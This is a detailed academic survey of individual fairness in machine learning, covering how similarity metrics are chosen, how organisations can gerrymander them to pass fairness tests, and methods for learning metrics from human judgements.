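One might instead give each applicant a range of merit. If Claire's range is 60 to 70 with her first score and 61 to 71 with her second, both ends have risen, so her application has improved. Bridget's range might be 50 to 80, which contains both of Claire's, so neither applicant is better than the other, and the contradiction is gone. Chang (2005) proved in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that, under some plausible assumptions, this is the only way of comparing ranges that allows such cases.

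Chang nevertheless thinks that ranges fail once there are three items. If no two of them can be ranked, their ranges must lie one inside another, so anything better than the items with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the third. But a mixture of any two of apple, orange and pineapple juice could be tastier than either juice alone without being tastier than the third, so the ranges fail whichever juice has the middle one. Similarly, an applicant for admission could be better than any two of a volunteer, a scientist and a musician without being better than the third.

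The last option is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of applicants and leaves others unranked. Fleisher finds this promising but objects that it would have to treat Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, even though Claire's application has clearly improved. This objection seems too pessimistic, because leaving two applicants unranked is different from declaring a tie. A partial ordering can place Claire with 1320 above Claire with 1300 and leave Bridget unranked against both. Fleisher's stronger objection is that an ordering does not give the size of any difference, so it cannot determine how far apart two people's chances may be.

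Group fairness avoids these difficulties because, as Fleisher points out, it requires people's group membership but no measure of how alike they are.

### Parity, vagueness and clumps

The reason the choice is hard also affects what the committee should do. In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen use a hiring example to compare several explanations. A technology company wants to hire an ethicist and has three strong candidates. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist with experience of ethical development in industry. A machine learning system ranks Alex just above Bill, perhaps because Alex has one more publication. The recruiters doubt that the system can rank Alex against Connie at all.

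Some philosophers would say that the recruiters merely lack information, a view Sahlgren and Laitinen call eliminativism. It implies that Alex is better than, worse than, or exactly equal to Connie, and that a good enough system could find out which. The same reasoning suggests that there is a correct distance between Bridget and Claire, which the committee has yet to discover.

Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, that Alex and Connie are "on a par", meaning they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equal. One of her arguments, as Sahlgren and Laitinen present it, uses a fourth candidate, Don, who is a much weaker philosopher than Alex. Connie is comparable to Don because she is clearly better than him. Suppose Don then improves in small steps until he is as good as Alex. Chang holds that if two very different candidates are comparable, a small change in one respect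 cannot make them incomparable. Connie therefore stays comparable to Don at every step, so she must be comparable to Alex too.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, though removing enough grains does.

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, thinks the hard choices are cases of vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple is definitely not, but some colours in between are borderline. Each precise way of drawing the line is a "sharpening", and a claim is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening. Bridget may be better than Claire under some sharpenings of "better applicant" and worse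 under others, while Claire with 1320 is better than Claire with 1300 under all of them. The numbers are consistent within each sharpening, so there is no contradiction.

Broome used to rely on what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who likes to take his holidays in large countries and has no other preference. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

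Broome also argues that comparisons seem to change gradually. As Claire's score rises, her case against Bridget presumably gets stronger, even before it is decisive. Vagueness explains this, because more and more sharpenings favour Claire. It is less clear how her case could strengthen if she and Bridget were definitely on a par the whole time. Broome regards this argument as inconclusive.

Vagueness is the more convenient diagnosis for someone building a metric. They could keep a family of metrics, one for each sharpening, and call a system definitely unfair if it fails under every one. Suppose Bridget is close to Claire under one metric and close to Dan under another. A system that gives her a far worse chance than it gives either of them fails under both metrics. Bridget could then prove that the system was unfair, but not which of the two she should be compared with. If Chang is right,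 no sharpening ranks Bridget and Claire correctly, though a metric that only limits how differently they are treated could still be reasonable.

Sahlgren and Laitinen also consider Nien-hê Hsieh's idea that some values are "clumpy", like grades. Two essays can both deserve the top grade even if one is slightly better. On this view, Alex with a score of 0.90 and Bill with 0.89 may be exactly equal in hiring-worthiness. Sahlgren and Laitinen use this to separate two kinds of similarity that Fleisher's problem combines. One more publication makes two candidates' files less alike, but it may not change how fairness requires the company to treat them.

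The distinction matters in applying Finnish law, which lets an employer favour a candidate from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". This could mean candidates in the same clump, if hiring-worthiness is clumpy, or candidates who are on a par, if Chang is right. Either way, the employer need not hire anyone worse. An eliminativist would say that choosing the lower-ranked candidate is irrational on qualifications alone, though equity might justify it.

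Chang replies that calling members of a clump "equal" misuses the word, since one member can be better than another. Hsieh can say that they are equal only at a certain level of precision. But people readily infer that if Mozart was a greater genius than Salieri, and Salieri a greater genius than some terrible sculptor, then Mozart was a greater genius than the sculptor. Chang thinks Hsieh's account would block this inference, because two musicians can be compared more precisely than a musician and a sculptor.

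Clumps also need boundaries. If the top clump starts at 0.80, a candidate who scores 0.80 counts as equal to one who scores 0.90 but not to one who scores 0.79.

### Sharp cut-offs

Johnson and Jordan object that the maxim "treat like cases alike" would forbid a minimum driving age. Their objection raises a more general problem about boundaries. Suppose that each year of age adds 0.1 to the distance between two people. Someone who turns 17 today and someone who turns 17 tomorrow are less than 0.0003 apart, but only the first may drive today. To satisfy the Lipschitz condition, the state would have to spread the change over ten years, perhaps with a licence lottery in which people's chances rose by ten percentage points a year.

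The state could avoid this by choosing a metric that puts people on either side of the birthday at distance 1. But that metric would only copy the existing rule, so nobody could use it to judge whether the rule was fair.

In 2018, Johnson and Jordan concluded that the maxim is "always either unhelpful or pernicious". Their 2025 version is more favourable in one respect, since they derive from the maxim both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. But they still think it decides far more cases than anyone would want. According to Fleisher, they found that plausible weaker versions of the maxim that don't use a metric do little to promote justice.

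A defender could reply that the driving age treats people almost identically over their whole lives, because everyone reaches it and the younger teenager waits only one more day. This is a good answer for driving but not for every cut-off. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Two people who commit otherwise identical murders, one the day before turning 18 and the other on the birthday itself, can receive very different sentences, and waiting does not remove the difference.

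Berg observes in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice* that bright-line age rules use age as an imperfect stand-in for culpability and guarantee that some juveniles receive too little punishment. A court might still prefer these rules, even though they breach the Lipschitz condition, because a birth date is easy to check, while judging each defendant's maturity would leave more room for error and prejudice.

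### The rules of a metric

Distances also have to obey rules that people's judgements of similarity do not always follow. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) lists three: (1) distances are never negative, and the distance from a thing to itself is zero; (2) the distance between two things is the same in both directions; and (3) distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two things is never greater than the distance through a third. Dwork and colleagues note that their definition strictly needs only the first two rules, though some of their proofs use the third.

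Tversky tested the rule that similarity is the same in both directions, using 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent member. When he asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. He then asked two groups of 77 to rate the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. He attributed this to people giving more weight to the features of whichever item they are asked about first. He expected no such effect when people are asked how similar two things are to each other, and he accepted that the rule holds in many contexts.

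For the triangle inequality, Tversky gave only an example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* (Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues, 2017) tested the rule with 431 people recruited online, using a standard formula to convert similarity ratings into distances. If people rated at random, a quarter of the results would break the rule. Violations were significantly more common than that for 4 of 19 sets of three countries, including Tversky's, and for 10 of 21 sets of other items, such as razor, knife and fork.

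Yearsley and colleagues chose the items because they seemed likely to produce violations, so the results do not show how common violations are. When they left out ratings that made a violation impossible, the result for countries was no longer statistically significant. Tversky's example also switches from comparing geography to comparing politics. An admissions committee that fixed the relevant respects in advance would remove at least that source of inconsistency.

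A university could keep the inconsistent judgements and apply the Lipschitz condition to them, but some would have no effect. If an arbiter puts Bridget at 0.1 from Claire but Claire at 0.2 from Bridget, their chances can differ by at most ten percentage points, because the gap between two chances is the same in both directions. The condition also enforces the triangle inequality. Suppose an arbiter judges that Dan and Ella are 0.1 apart because both won science prizes, that Ella and Farah are 0.1 apart because both volunteer, and that Dan and Farah are 0.6 apart. Dan's chance must be within ten percentage points of Ella's, and hers within ten of Farah's, so Dan's and Farah's chances can differ by at most 20 points, even though the arbiter put them 0.6 apart. Among thousands of applicants there will be many people like Ella, and chains of them could force a university to give similar chances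 to applicants whom everyone considers very different.

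## How the decision-maker's interests and biases enter through the metric

In the Hard Admissions Choice, the committee could defend any distance between Bridget and Claire from 0.10 to 0.40. *The Fairness Field Guide* assigns the choice to the people who set the policy. At a bank or university, these people usually work for the organisation whose decisions the metric is meant to limit. Critics can object that the organisation will write its own preferences into the metric and then pass the test easily.

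Dwork and colleagues distrusted the decision-maker, so they left the sorting of people to the advertising network. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric in most cases. If the bank supplies the metric instead, keeping the bank away from the data does very little to protect its customers.

### Features, weights and scale

A lender might rate the difference between two applicants in income, repayment record and postcode, each from 0 to 1, and take a weighted sum as the distance. Two applicants have the same income and repayment record, but live in neighbourhoods that the lender rates as completely different. Its system gives one an 80% chance of a loan and the other 50%, a gap of 0.3. The system fails if postcode has a weight of 0.1, because the applicants are then only 0.1 apart, but passes if the weight is 0.4. The lender could justify the higher weight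 by pointing out that house prices affect how much it recovers when a borrower defaults.

Someone chooses the metric's features before anyone sets their weights. A review, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), defines similarity by closeness in non-sensitive features. This definition keeps race out of the metric but lets the postcode in, unless someone has listed it as sensitive too. It also rules out the adjustments for disadvantage that Dwork and colleagues wanted to allow. Missing features can also matter. If the lender's files do not record why a borrower missed a payment, the metric cannot treat a borrower who was in hospital as more similar to people who paid on time.

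The scale is easier to overlook. In the 100-point example, dividing the gap between two SAT scores by 400 put applicants with 1500 and 1600 at a distance of 0.25. A designer could just as naturally divide by 1,600, the highest possible score, which gives 0.0625. A system that gives these applicants chances of 60% and 80% passes on the first scale and fails on the second, although both scales use only the test score.

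Dwork and colleagues note that when statistical distance measures differences in treatment, very similar people should be close to 0 apart and very dissimilar people close to 1. Someone still has to decide how large a gap makes two applicants as different as people can be. Dividing the gap in SAT scores by 400 puts applicants with 1000 and 1400 at distance 1, so their chances of admission may differ by any amount. Dividing it by 1,600 puts no two applicants more than 0.75 apart, because scores run from 400 to 1600. Many papers multiply the distance by a constant that looks like a technical parameter but has the same effect, so setting it at 4 turns the second scale into the first.

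### Why it pays to declare people different

An organisation wants to accept one person and reject another, and the two are at distance *d*, somewhere between 0 and 1. It counts a loss of 1 whenever either of them gets the outcome it did not want. If the first person has a chance *p* of acceptance and the second a chance *q*, the organisation's average loss is

((1 − *p*) + *q*) / 2 = (1 − (*p* − *q*)) / 2.

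To lower this loss, the organisation must widen the gap *p* − *q*, which the Lipschitz condition limits to *d*. The lowest average loss is therefore (1 − *d*)/2. Raising the distance from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.45 to 0.25. At a distance of 1 the organisation loses nothing, because the condition no longer restricts its decisions.

The incentive is in the same direction with more people and other loss functions. Raising a distance never rules out a classifier that the condition allowed before, so it can lower the lowest possible loss but cannot raise it. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) makes the same point about a simpler version of individual fairness, in which any two people either count as similar or do not. A classifier that is fair under one similarity relation remains fair under any narrower one.

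A decision-maker can use the linear program to find which distances are worth raising. Its dual gives each constraint a shadow price, which is the rate at which the loss would fall if that constraint were loosened slightly. For the two people above, the shadow price is 0.5 per unit of distance. With 1,000 applicants, typically only a small share of the 499,500 pairs will have a shadow price above 0, so a dishonest university could raise only those pairs' distances.

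A hostile organisation can first build the system it wants, then define the distance between two people as the difference in how the system treats them. These distances obey all the rules of a metric, and the system passes the fairness test exactly. The metric even looks strict, because it may put many pairs close to 0, whereas any critic would notice a crude metric that puts everyone at distance 1. A careful organisation would then look for a respectable formula that approximates these distances.

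A large distance may still be right. If one applicant to a medical school has studied chemistry and another has not, the distance between them may reasonably be near 1. The school gains nothing by separating two people it wants to treat alike. Critics should therefore look first at the distances that benefit the organisation, especially those that disadvantage members of a protected group.

### Räz on gerrymandering

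In politics, gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Räz uses the word for changing a system's scores so that they still satisfy one fairness measure but open a gap between groups on another. Dwork and colleagues had described how to do this while satisfying statistical parity, and they proposed individual fairness partly to prevent it. Räz shows that individual fairness can also be gerrymandered, both through the choice of metric and through what a system may do under a fixed one.

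Räz's result about the metric depends on how much information people's files contain. A set of features has unique identifiers if no two people have the same entries, as with a DNA sequence, a fingerprint or a photograph of the face. Räz combines such features with a metric that sets the distance between two people to 0 if their entries are identical and to 1 otherwise. Any two people are then at distance 1, and he proves that every system therefore satisfies individual fairness.

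An organisation is unlikely to propose that metric openly, but a less extreme one can have much the same effect if it gives enough weight to features that set individuals apart. For example, a university might record 40 facts about each applicant and define the distance between two applicants as the share of facts on which they differ. It could defend this metric as thorough because it uses every fact in the file. Suppose two applicants have the same grades, test scores and courses, which make up 10 of the facts, but differ in the other 30, such as birthday, postcode and favourite sport. The distance between them is 0.75, so individual fairness allows the university to give one a 95% chance of admission and the other 20%.

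One might try to avoid this by ignoring people's features and comparing only their true chances of success. Räz examines a version of this called absolute individual fairness, which requires that two people with exactly the same chance receive the same prediction. He proves that a system does this if and only if its predictions distinguish between people no more finely than their true chances do. The requirement is strict if many applicants have exactly the same chance of graduating. But if one has a 71.3% chance and another 71.4%, it does not limit how differently the university treats them. Räz uses a statistical theorem to argue that detailed files will usually produce such fine distinctions.

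Gradual distances would help, because a metric based on the difference between applicants' chances of graduating would put these two only 0.001 apart. But the university would have to know everyone's true chance of graduating, and it would then have little need for a system to predict it.

Räz also uses unique identifiers to argue against Binns, who held that individual fairness is not individualised justice. Räz writes that if the features are detailed enough, individual fairness distinguishes between any two people and so becomes a kind of individualised justice. This seems too generous to individual fairness, since an empty condition lets an official treat each person differently, for any reason or none, without considering anyone's circumstances.

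A decision-maker with no say over the metric can still exploit what it permits. One of Räz's methods is folding, which reverses the order of scores within a range. Another is local contraction, which can give everyone within a range the range's lowest score and move everyone above it down by the range's width. No two people's scores end up further apart than before.

This example applies both methods to scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Group A has 20 people at 0.2, 60 spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20 at 0.7. Group B has 60 people at 0.3, 20 spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20 at 0.9.

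| | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After local contraction | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| After folding | 0.35 | 0.39 |

If the original scores satisfied individual fairness, the altered scores do too, but the groups' averages are no longer equal. Räz proves that such a gap appears if one group is more concentrated in the range and equal shares of both groups lie above it. Folding makes the gap twice as large as contraction does. By his count, folding reverses the order of all 1,770 pairs among the 60 members of group A in the range, but only 190 pairs among the 20 members of group B. Contraction turns the same pairs into ties.

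Räz thinks designers are most likely to use contractions innocently, for instance when they sort scores into risk bands. Checking the order of scores would not expose a contraction, because nobody moves ahead of anybody else. Ordinary rounding into bands, however, can breach the condition because it moves people on either side of a boundary further apart.

These attacks work only when the groups' scores have different distributions. If A and B had the same distribution, any attack on A would also hurt B, so individual fairness would protect A as long as the designer cared about B.

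Räz would keep individual fairness. He sees merit in making designers state their choices, and he accepts that it prevents some unfair treatment within groups that group requirements miss. He would combine it with group requirements, which would expose both changes in the table. Where the order of people's scores matters, he would add a requirement to preserve it. Where some predictions are incommensurable, he would accept a weaker condition that needs no metric on them. He also wants anyone who proposes a fairness measure to consider which people and features it will cover, because the same condition can be strict for a short file but impose almost no constraint on a long one.

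### Credit scores as ready-made metrics

A decision-maker can avoid many of these choices by adopting an existing number, such as a credit score. A lender that does so can point out that it did not invent the score to pass a fairness test.

A credit score summarises a person's dealings with lenders, which lenders' earlier decisions helped to shape. Suppose Maria and Nora would be equally reliable borrowers, but banks have refused to lend in Maria's neighbourhood. She has no record of repaying a loan and a score of 620, while Nora has 730. If scores run from 300 to 850 and the metric divides the gap between two scores by that range of 550, Maria and Nora are 0.2 apart. A lender may then give Maria a chance of a loan 20 percentage points below Nora's and still satisfy individual fairness. If it turns her down, her record stays empty and the next lender sees the same gap. How much past discrimination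 real credit scores reflect is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between scores.

The test becomes circular if the lender also bases its decisions on the score. Suppose its system subtracts 300 from each applicant's score, divides by 550 and uses the result as the chance of a loan. Maria has a 58% chance and Nora 78%, so the gap equals the distance between them, as it does for every other pair. The system would pass however biased the scores were, because the test compares the score with itself.

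Dwork and colleagues remark in a footnote that because a credit score is a single number, people are inclined to read it as a measure of quality rather than similarity. Two borrowers with the same score can be quite different. A 20-year-old with a short credit record and a 50-year-old recovering from bankruptcy may both have a score of 650. If distance is the difference between scores, theirs is 0, and a lender must give them the same chance of a loan. That may be right if both are equally likely to repay, but this reason doesn't apply to a landlord who uses the score to compare tenants.

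Newer data could bring the same problem. Dwork and colleagues discuss a 2010 report that life insurers were experimenting with marketing databases, because food purchases and exercise habits correlate with certain diseases. The insurers would speed up applications from people who looked like good risks and send everyone else through the traditional assessment. If the insurers learned what a good risk looks like from their existing customers, applicants from communities they had neglected would look unfamiliar.

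### Manipulation, honest bias and convenience

Räz distinguishes malignant gerrymandering, where someone intends to create a gap between groups, from the non-malignant kind, where the gap is unintended. The distinction applies to metrics too. An employer's metric might add 0.2 to the distance between two candidates if one of them has taken a two-year career break. A hostile employer could choose this rule to keep mothers out, while another could choose it out of a sincere belief that people who stay in work are more reliable, without asking who usually takes career breaks. The metric permits the same treatment of mothers in both cases, so a critic can object to it without proving intent. Intent matters more after the objection, because the sincere employer may drop the rule once someone points out its effect, while the hostile one will probably look for another proxy.

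*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting when events such as deaths will occur, warns that people have to define similarity for each context and may introduce bias when they do. Fleisher has the same worry about arbiters' judgements. He adds that a metric may inherit biases unnoticed, and that group statistics can reveal those that appear only in the aggregate. The honest employer might discover its mistake by comparing how often it hires mothers with how often it hires other candidates.

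Sometimes nobody has judged which people count as alike. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) write that choosing a distance generally requires deep knowledge of the domain, then adopt Euclidean distance "for simplicity". That choice is defensible for comparing several methods under one fixed distance, as they wanted to do. It would be harder to defend if a bank copied it to test its own lending.

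Researchers' use of such shortcuts is understandable because, as *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) observes, even experts find it hard to turn their views about who should be treated like whom into a numerical metric. The paper mentions two earlier papers that assumed a distance, such as a weighted Euclidean distance, and tried to learn the weights.

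Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. On raw data, the units determine how much each feature counts, so the metric is less neutral than it may look. Two applicants with the same grades and test scores 100 points apart are at a distance of 100, while two with the same test score and grade averages of 4.0 and 2.0 are at a distance of only 2.

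Designers often correct for this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. If the standard deviation is 200 points for the test and 0.5 for grades, the first pair is 0.5 apart and the second pair is 4 apart. The correction makes 400 test points equivalent to one grade point. Nobody chose this exchange rate on its merits, and it would change if a different set of people applied.

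*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* takes more care, but its data preparation also contains assumptions. Before measuring distances, it removes the directions in which the average features of sensitive groups differ. This comes close to the worldview "we're all equal", since it treats those average differences as irrelevant to similarity. The method then compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions, in which closer neighbours are meant to count for more. With the settings used in the main experiments, however, a neighbour at the maximum distance of 5 has 97.5% of the weight of one at distance 0, so all neighbours count almost equally.

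Software can hide the choice even further. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes a consistency score that compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of their nearest neighbours. Users can change the number of neighbours, which is five by default, but the function has no setting for the distance. Another toolkit, fairdo, also defaults to five neighbours. Its function accepts additional arguments but, according to its documentation, does not currently use them, so passing a distance to it would have no effect.

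Everyone has five nearest neighbours, even if none of them is similar, so an applicant with a very unusual file gets compared with whoever is least different. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* avoids this by comparing people only with others within a maximum distance, but some people then have nobody to be compared with. They automatically get an unfairness score of 0, which the paper warns is not evidence of fairness. Fewer than 2% of the people tested in an income dataset had no one within range, compared with 25% to 27% in a dataset of heart attack patients.

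The paper reports these shares separately. A hospital that published only the percentage of patients with a high unfairness score could improve its result by lowering the maximum distance until more patients had no neighbours. It would have the same incentive to declare people different as the organisation in the derivation. A default maximum distance that nobody had checked could also make the result look better by accident.

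### What a stated metric exposes

Defenders of individual fairness can reply that every decision system contains judgements about who is alike, and that a metric at least makes someone write them down. A system trained only for accuracy might treat a 100-point gap as worth 20 percentage points without anyone deciding that it should. Binns wants people to state the assumptions behind their fairness measures, and a metric is one way to do so. Räz agrees that explicit choices are valuable, but sees no reason why they must take the form of a metric. A university could instead publish a list of features that may not affect admission, or of groups whose acceptance rates it will compare.

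The advantage of a metric over such lists is that its builders must decide how much each difference matters. A list would show only that a lender considers the postcode, but if the lender's formula gives the postcode a weight of 0.4, a critic can ask why living across a railway line should lower an applicant's chance of a loan by up to 40 percentage points.

The reply holds if critics can see the formula and it is simple enough to understand. It is much weaker if the metric is a program with thousands of fitted numbers, since a bias can be as hard to find there as in the system under test. Even a simple formula does not reveal what the lender failed to record, such as the reason for a missed payment.

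When the lender chooses the metric also matters. If it commits to one before building its system, it risks failing its own test. If it chooses afterwards, it can raise the weight on postcodes until the system passes. The public would then see a weight of 0.4, but not the lower weights under which the system had failed.

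## How a metric can be learned from people's judgements

Several researchers have proposed inferring the weights in a lender's metric from other people's answers about particular applicants, rather than letting the lender choose them. They observe that people can often recognise unfair treatment even if they could not write down a formula for how alike two people are. Their methods differ in the questions put to an arbiter (a person who judges similarity or fairness), the assumptions made about the metric behind the answers, and whether they produce a metric.

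Most of these ideas date from 2018 to 2020, and some later work still takes the metric as given. For instance, *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies individual fairness to pairs of questions and possible answers, and its learning algorithm receives the metric at the start.

### Distances from a few representative people

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) asks arbiters two kinds of question. One is how far apart two applicants are, which they answer with a number. The other, a triplet question, is whether one applicant is closer to a second or to a third. Ilvento expects arbiters to find it hard to give consistent numbers, so the method needs only a few numerical answers.

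Ilvento's method underestimates the distances between people. This is safe because a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with smaller distances also satisfies it with the real ones. The method starts by measuring everyone's distance from a representative person. Suppose Ruth is the representative, Sam is 0.2 from her and Tara is 0.5 from her. By the triangle inequality, Sam and Tara must be at least 0.3 apart, so the method uses 0.3 as the distance between them.

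To find everyone's distance from Ruth, the algorithm first sorts the applicants using triplet questions, such as whether Ruth is closer to Sam or to Tara. This takes roughly 10,000 questions for 1,000 applicants. The algorithm then uses numerical questions to get Ruth's distances from the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen margin, it splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns the smaller distance to everyone in that part of the list. The number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants, or with 1 divided by the margin if that is larger. Asking for the distance between every pair of applicants would take 499,500 questions.

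Using a single representative can greatly underestimate distances. If Umar is also 0.5 from Ruth, the method puts Tara and Umar at distance 0, although they could be as much as 1 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the process with other representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair, which still cannot exceed the true distance. Suppose most applicants have at least 4% of the population within 0.02 of them. By Ilvento's formula, about 155 random representatives then give a 95% chance that the estimates of these applicants' distances from other people are at most 0.12 too low. At 10,000 triplet questions per representative, this takes more than a million questions, though Ilvento regards the guarantee as conservative and expects a cleverer choice of representatives to help.

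The learned metric must also work for new applicants, so Ilvento assumes that a program can learn from labelled examples whether someone is within a given distance of a representative. If it can, the metric will rarely overstate a distance by more than a small margin. If the arbiters agree with one another but no program can learn their judgements, Ilvento thinks the organisation should not take automation for granted, because replacing human judgement in sensitive settings is "a privilege and not a right".

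The basic version assumes that the arbiters always agree, never change their minds and make no errors. Ilvento also gives a version in which they can say that a comparison is too close to call and can give slightly wrong numbers, which makes the learned metric less accurate. In both versions, the metric can contradict the arbiters about who is more similar to whom, because it shrinks some distances more than others. The method doesn't assume a particular formula for the metric, but the designer still chooses the arbiters, the representatives, the margin and the features from which the program learns.

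Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, also ask for numbers, but only for a small random sample of pairs. A sample is enough because their requirement, metric multifairness, applies the Lipschitz condition to averages. The designer chooses comparison sets, each containing many pairs of people, such as applicants from two neighbouring towns who have the same grades. Within each set, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by no more than a small margin. As Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) note in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, the arbiter's numbers may even contain errors, as long as they are not biased in one direction.

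The protection is correspondingly weaker. Suppose a comparison set contains 100 pairs with an average distance of 0.05. A university could treat the applicants in 95 pairs identically and, in each of the other five, admit one applicant for certain and reject the other. The average difference in treatment is 0.05, so the university passes. Any group the designer leaves out of the comparison sets gets no guarantee.

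### Pairs who should be treated alike

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask stakeholders to compare pairs of people instead of giving numbers. For each pair, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers: treat the two alike, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or treat them in any way. The one-sided answers fill the gap that Ben-David and colleagues found in the original definition, because they identify which of the two people a system would treat unfairly.

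The algorithm produces a classifier directly from the stakeholders' answers, without first learning a metric. It looks for the most accurate randomised classifier that respects those answers, with two allowances. The first lets the chances of any two people differ from what the stakeholders asked for by a small amount. The second permits a limited average breach beyond that amount, with each constraint weighted by the share of stakeholders who want it. Suppose half the stakeholders say that Bridget should do at least as well as Claire, but the classifier gives Claire an 80% chance of admission and Bridget 50%. If the first allowance is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 exceeds it by 0.2. Because half the stakeholders want this constraint, the excess is multiplied by 0.5 and adds 0.1 to the sum from which the average is calculated.

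Jung and colleagues proved that the accuracy and the average breach carry over to the wider population if the sample of people and pairs is large enough. The required size grows with the complexity of the classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. The researchers did not assume that the stakeholders agree with one another, or that each stakeholder's answers are consistent. In their trial, 43 undergraduates each judged 50 pairs of criminal defendants.

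Because the second allowance is an average, the algorithm can break some constraints while satisfying others, and it will break those that reduce accuracy the most. A stakeholder's answer may therefore have no effect if she insists on equal treatment for two people whom the data clearly distinguish. The designer sets both allowances and chooses the stakeholders and the pool from which they see random pairs.

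*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* uses similar judgements to transform the data. Arbiters identify pairs of people who are equally deserving, and each pair is linked in a "fairness graph". The method then replaces each person's file with a shorter list of numbers, chosen so that linked people are close together and people with similar files stay close. The designer decides how much weight each aim gets. Any standard classifier can use the new numbers. Because they are weighted sums of the original features, the method can compute them for new applicants without further judgements.

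Some people are hard to compare directly. For example, strong researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than equally strong researchers in machine learning. The paper proposes ranking the members of each group separately, then linking people from different groups who fall in the same band, such as the top tenth. Applying this method to racial groups assumes a form of the worldview "we're all equal", since it treats people with the same rank within their groups as equally deserving, whatever the groups' overall records. The paper acknowledges this assumption in its fairness graph for defendants.

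The paper's tests used stand-ins for direct judgements about pairs, taking the links from residents' star ratings of their neighbourhoods, defendants' COMPAS scores and a simulated judge. The simulated test still suggests that a few judgements may be enough for good results, because links drawn from 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs gave results close to the best.

### The Mahalanobis metric

Several methods assume that the arbiters' judgements follow a Mahalanobis metric. This generalises straight-line distance by giving a weight to each feature and a further weight to each pair of features. With two features, if two people differ by *a* in the first and *b* in the second, the squared distance is

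*d*² = *w*₁*a*² + *w*₂*b*² + 2*cab*.

Setting *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 1 and *c* to 0 gives ordinary straight-line distance. The weights must never make *d*² negative. With more features, the weights form a table, or matrix, *K*, and the distance is √((*x* − *y*)ᵀ*K*(*x* − *y*)).

The weight *c* accounts for related features by letting a difference in one offset a difference in another. In the luck egalitarian example, tutoring adds 40 points to a test score, and those points should not count. Let *a* be the first applicant's score minus the second's, in hundreds of points, and let *b* be 1 if only the first applicant had a tutor. If *w*₁ is 1, *w*₂ is 0.16 and *c* is −0.4, the formula becomes *d*² = (*a* − 0.4*b*)². A tutored applicant who scored 1440 is then at distance 0 from an untutored applicant who scored 1400.

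*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee et al., 2020) shows how to learn such weights from groups of people whom someone considers comparable. The members of each group should differ only in ways that do not matter for the task, so the learned metric ignores the main ways in which they differ. For example, an arbiter might say that a tutored applicant who scored 1440 is comparable to an untutored one who scored 1400, and a tutored applicant who scored 1340 to an untutored one who scored 1300. In both pairs the tutored applicant scored 40 points higher, so the learned metric gives no weight to the combination of tutoring and 40 extra points. The designer has to trust whoever forms the groups, because if the members also differ in diligence, the metric may ignore diligence too.

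A Mahalanobis metric depends only on the differences between two files' feature values, so a 50-point gap in score counts the same between 1000 and 1050 as between 1500 and 1550. If an arbiter thinks such a gap matters only near the bottom of the scale, no Mahalanobis metric in these features can match her judgements, however many questions she answers.

### Flagging unfair decisions

A regulator may find it easier to object to actual decisions than to answer questions about applicants in advance. In the setting that Gillen and colleagues study, a few people apply in each round and the algorithm assigns each a probability of being chosen. An overseer then names every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between them, without saying how much more. The algorithm assumes that the overseer is applying some Mahalanobis metric and uses the feedback to rule out metrics.

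The learning algorithm then has to choose which of the remaining metrics to act on. Acting on one in the middle of the range speeds up learning, because a mistake rules out a good share of the others. Acting on the most permissive one allows the highest reward, but a mistake with it may rule out very little. Gillen and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns quickly while losing little reward. They proved that fairness violations above a chosen size occur in only a limited number of rounds, however long the algorithm runs. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of applicants per round and the square of the number of features, and it rises only slowly as the chosen size gets smaller.

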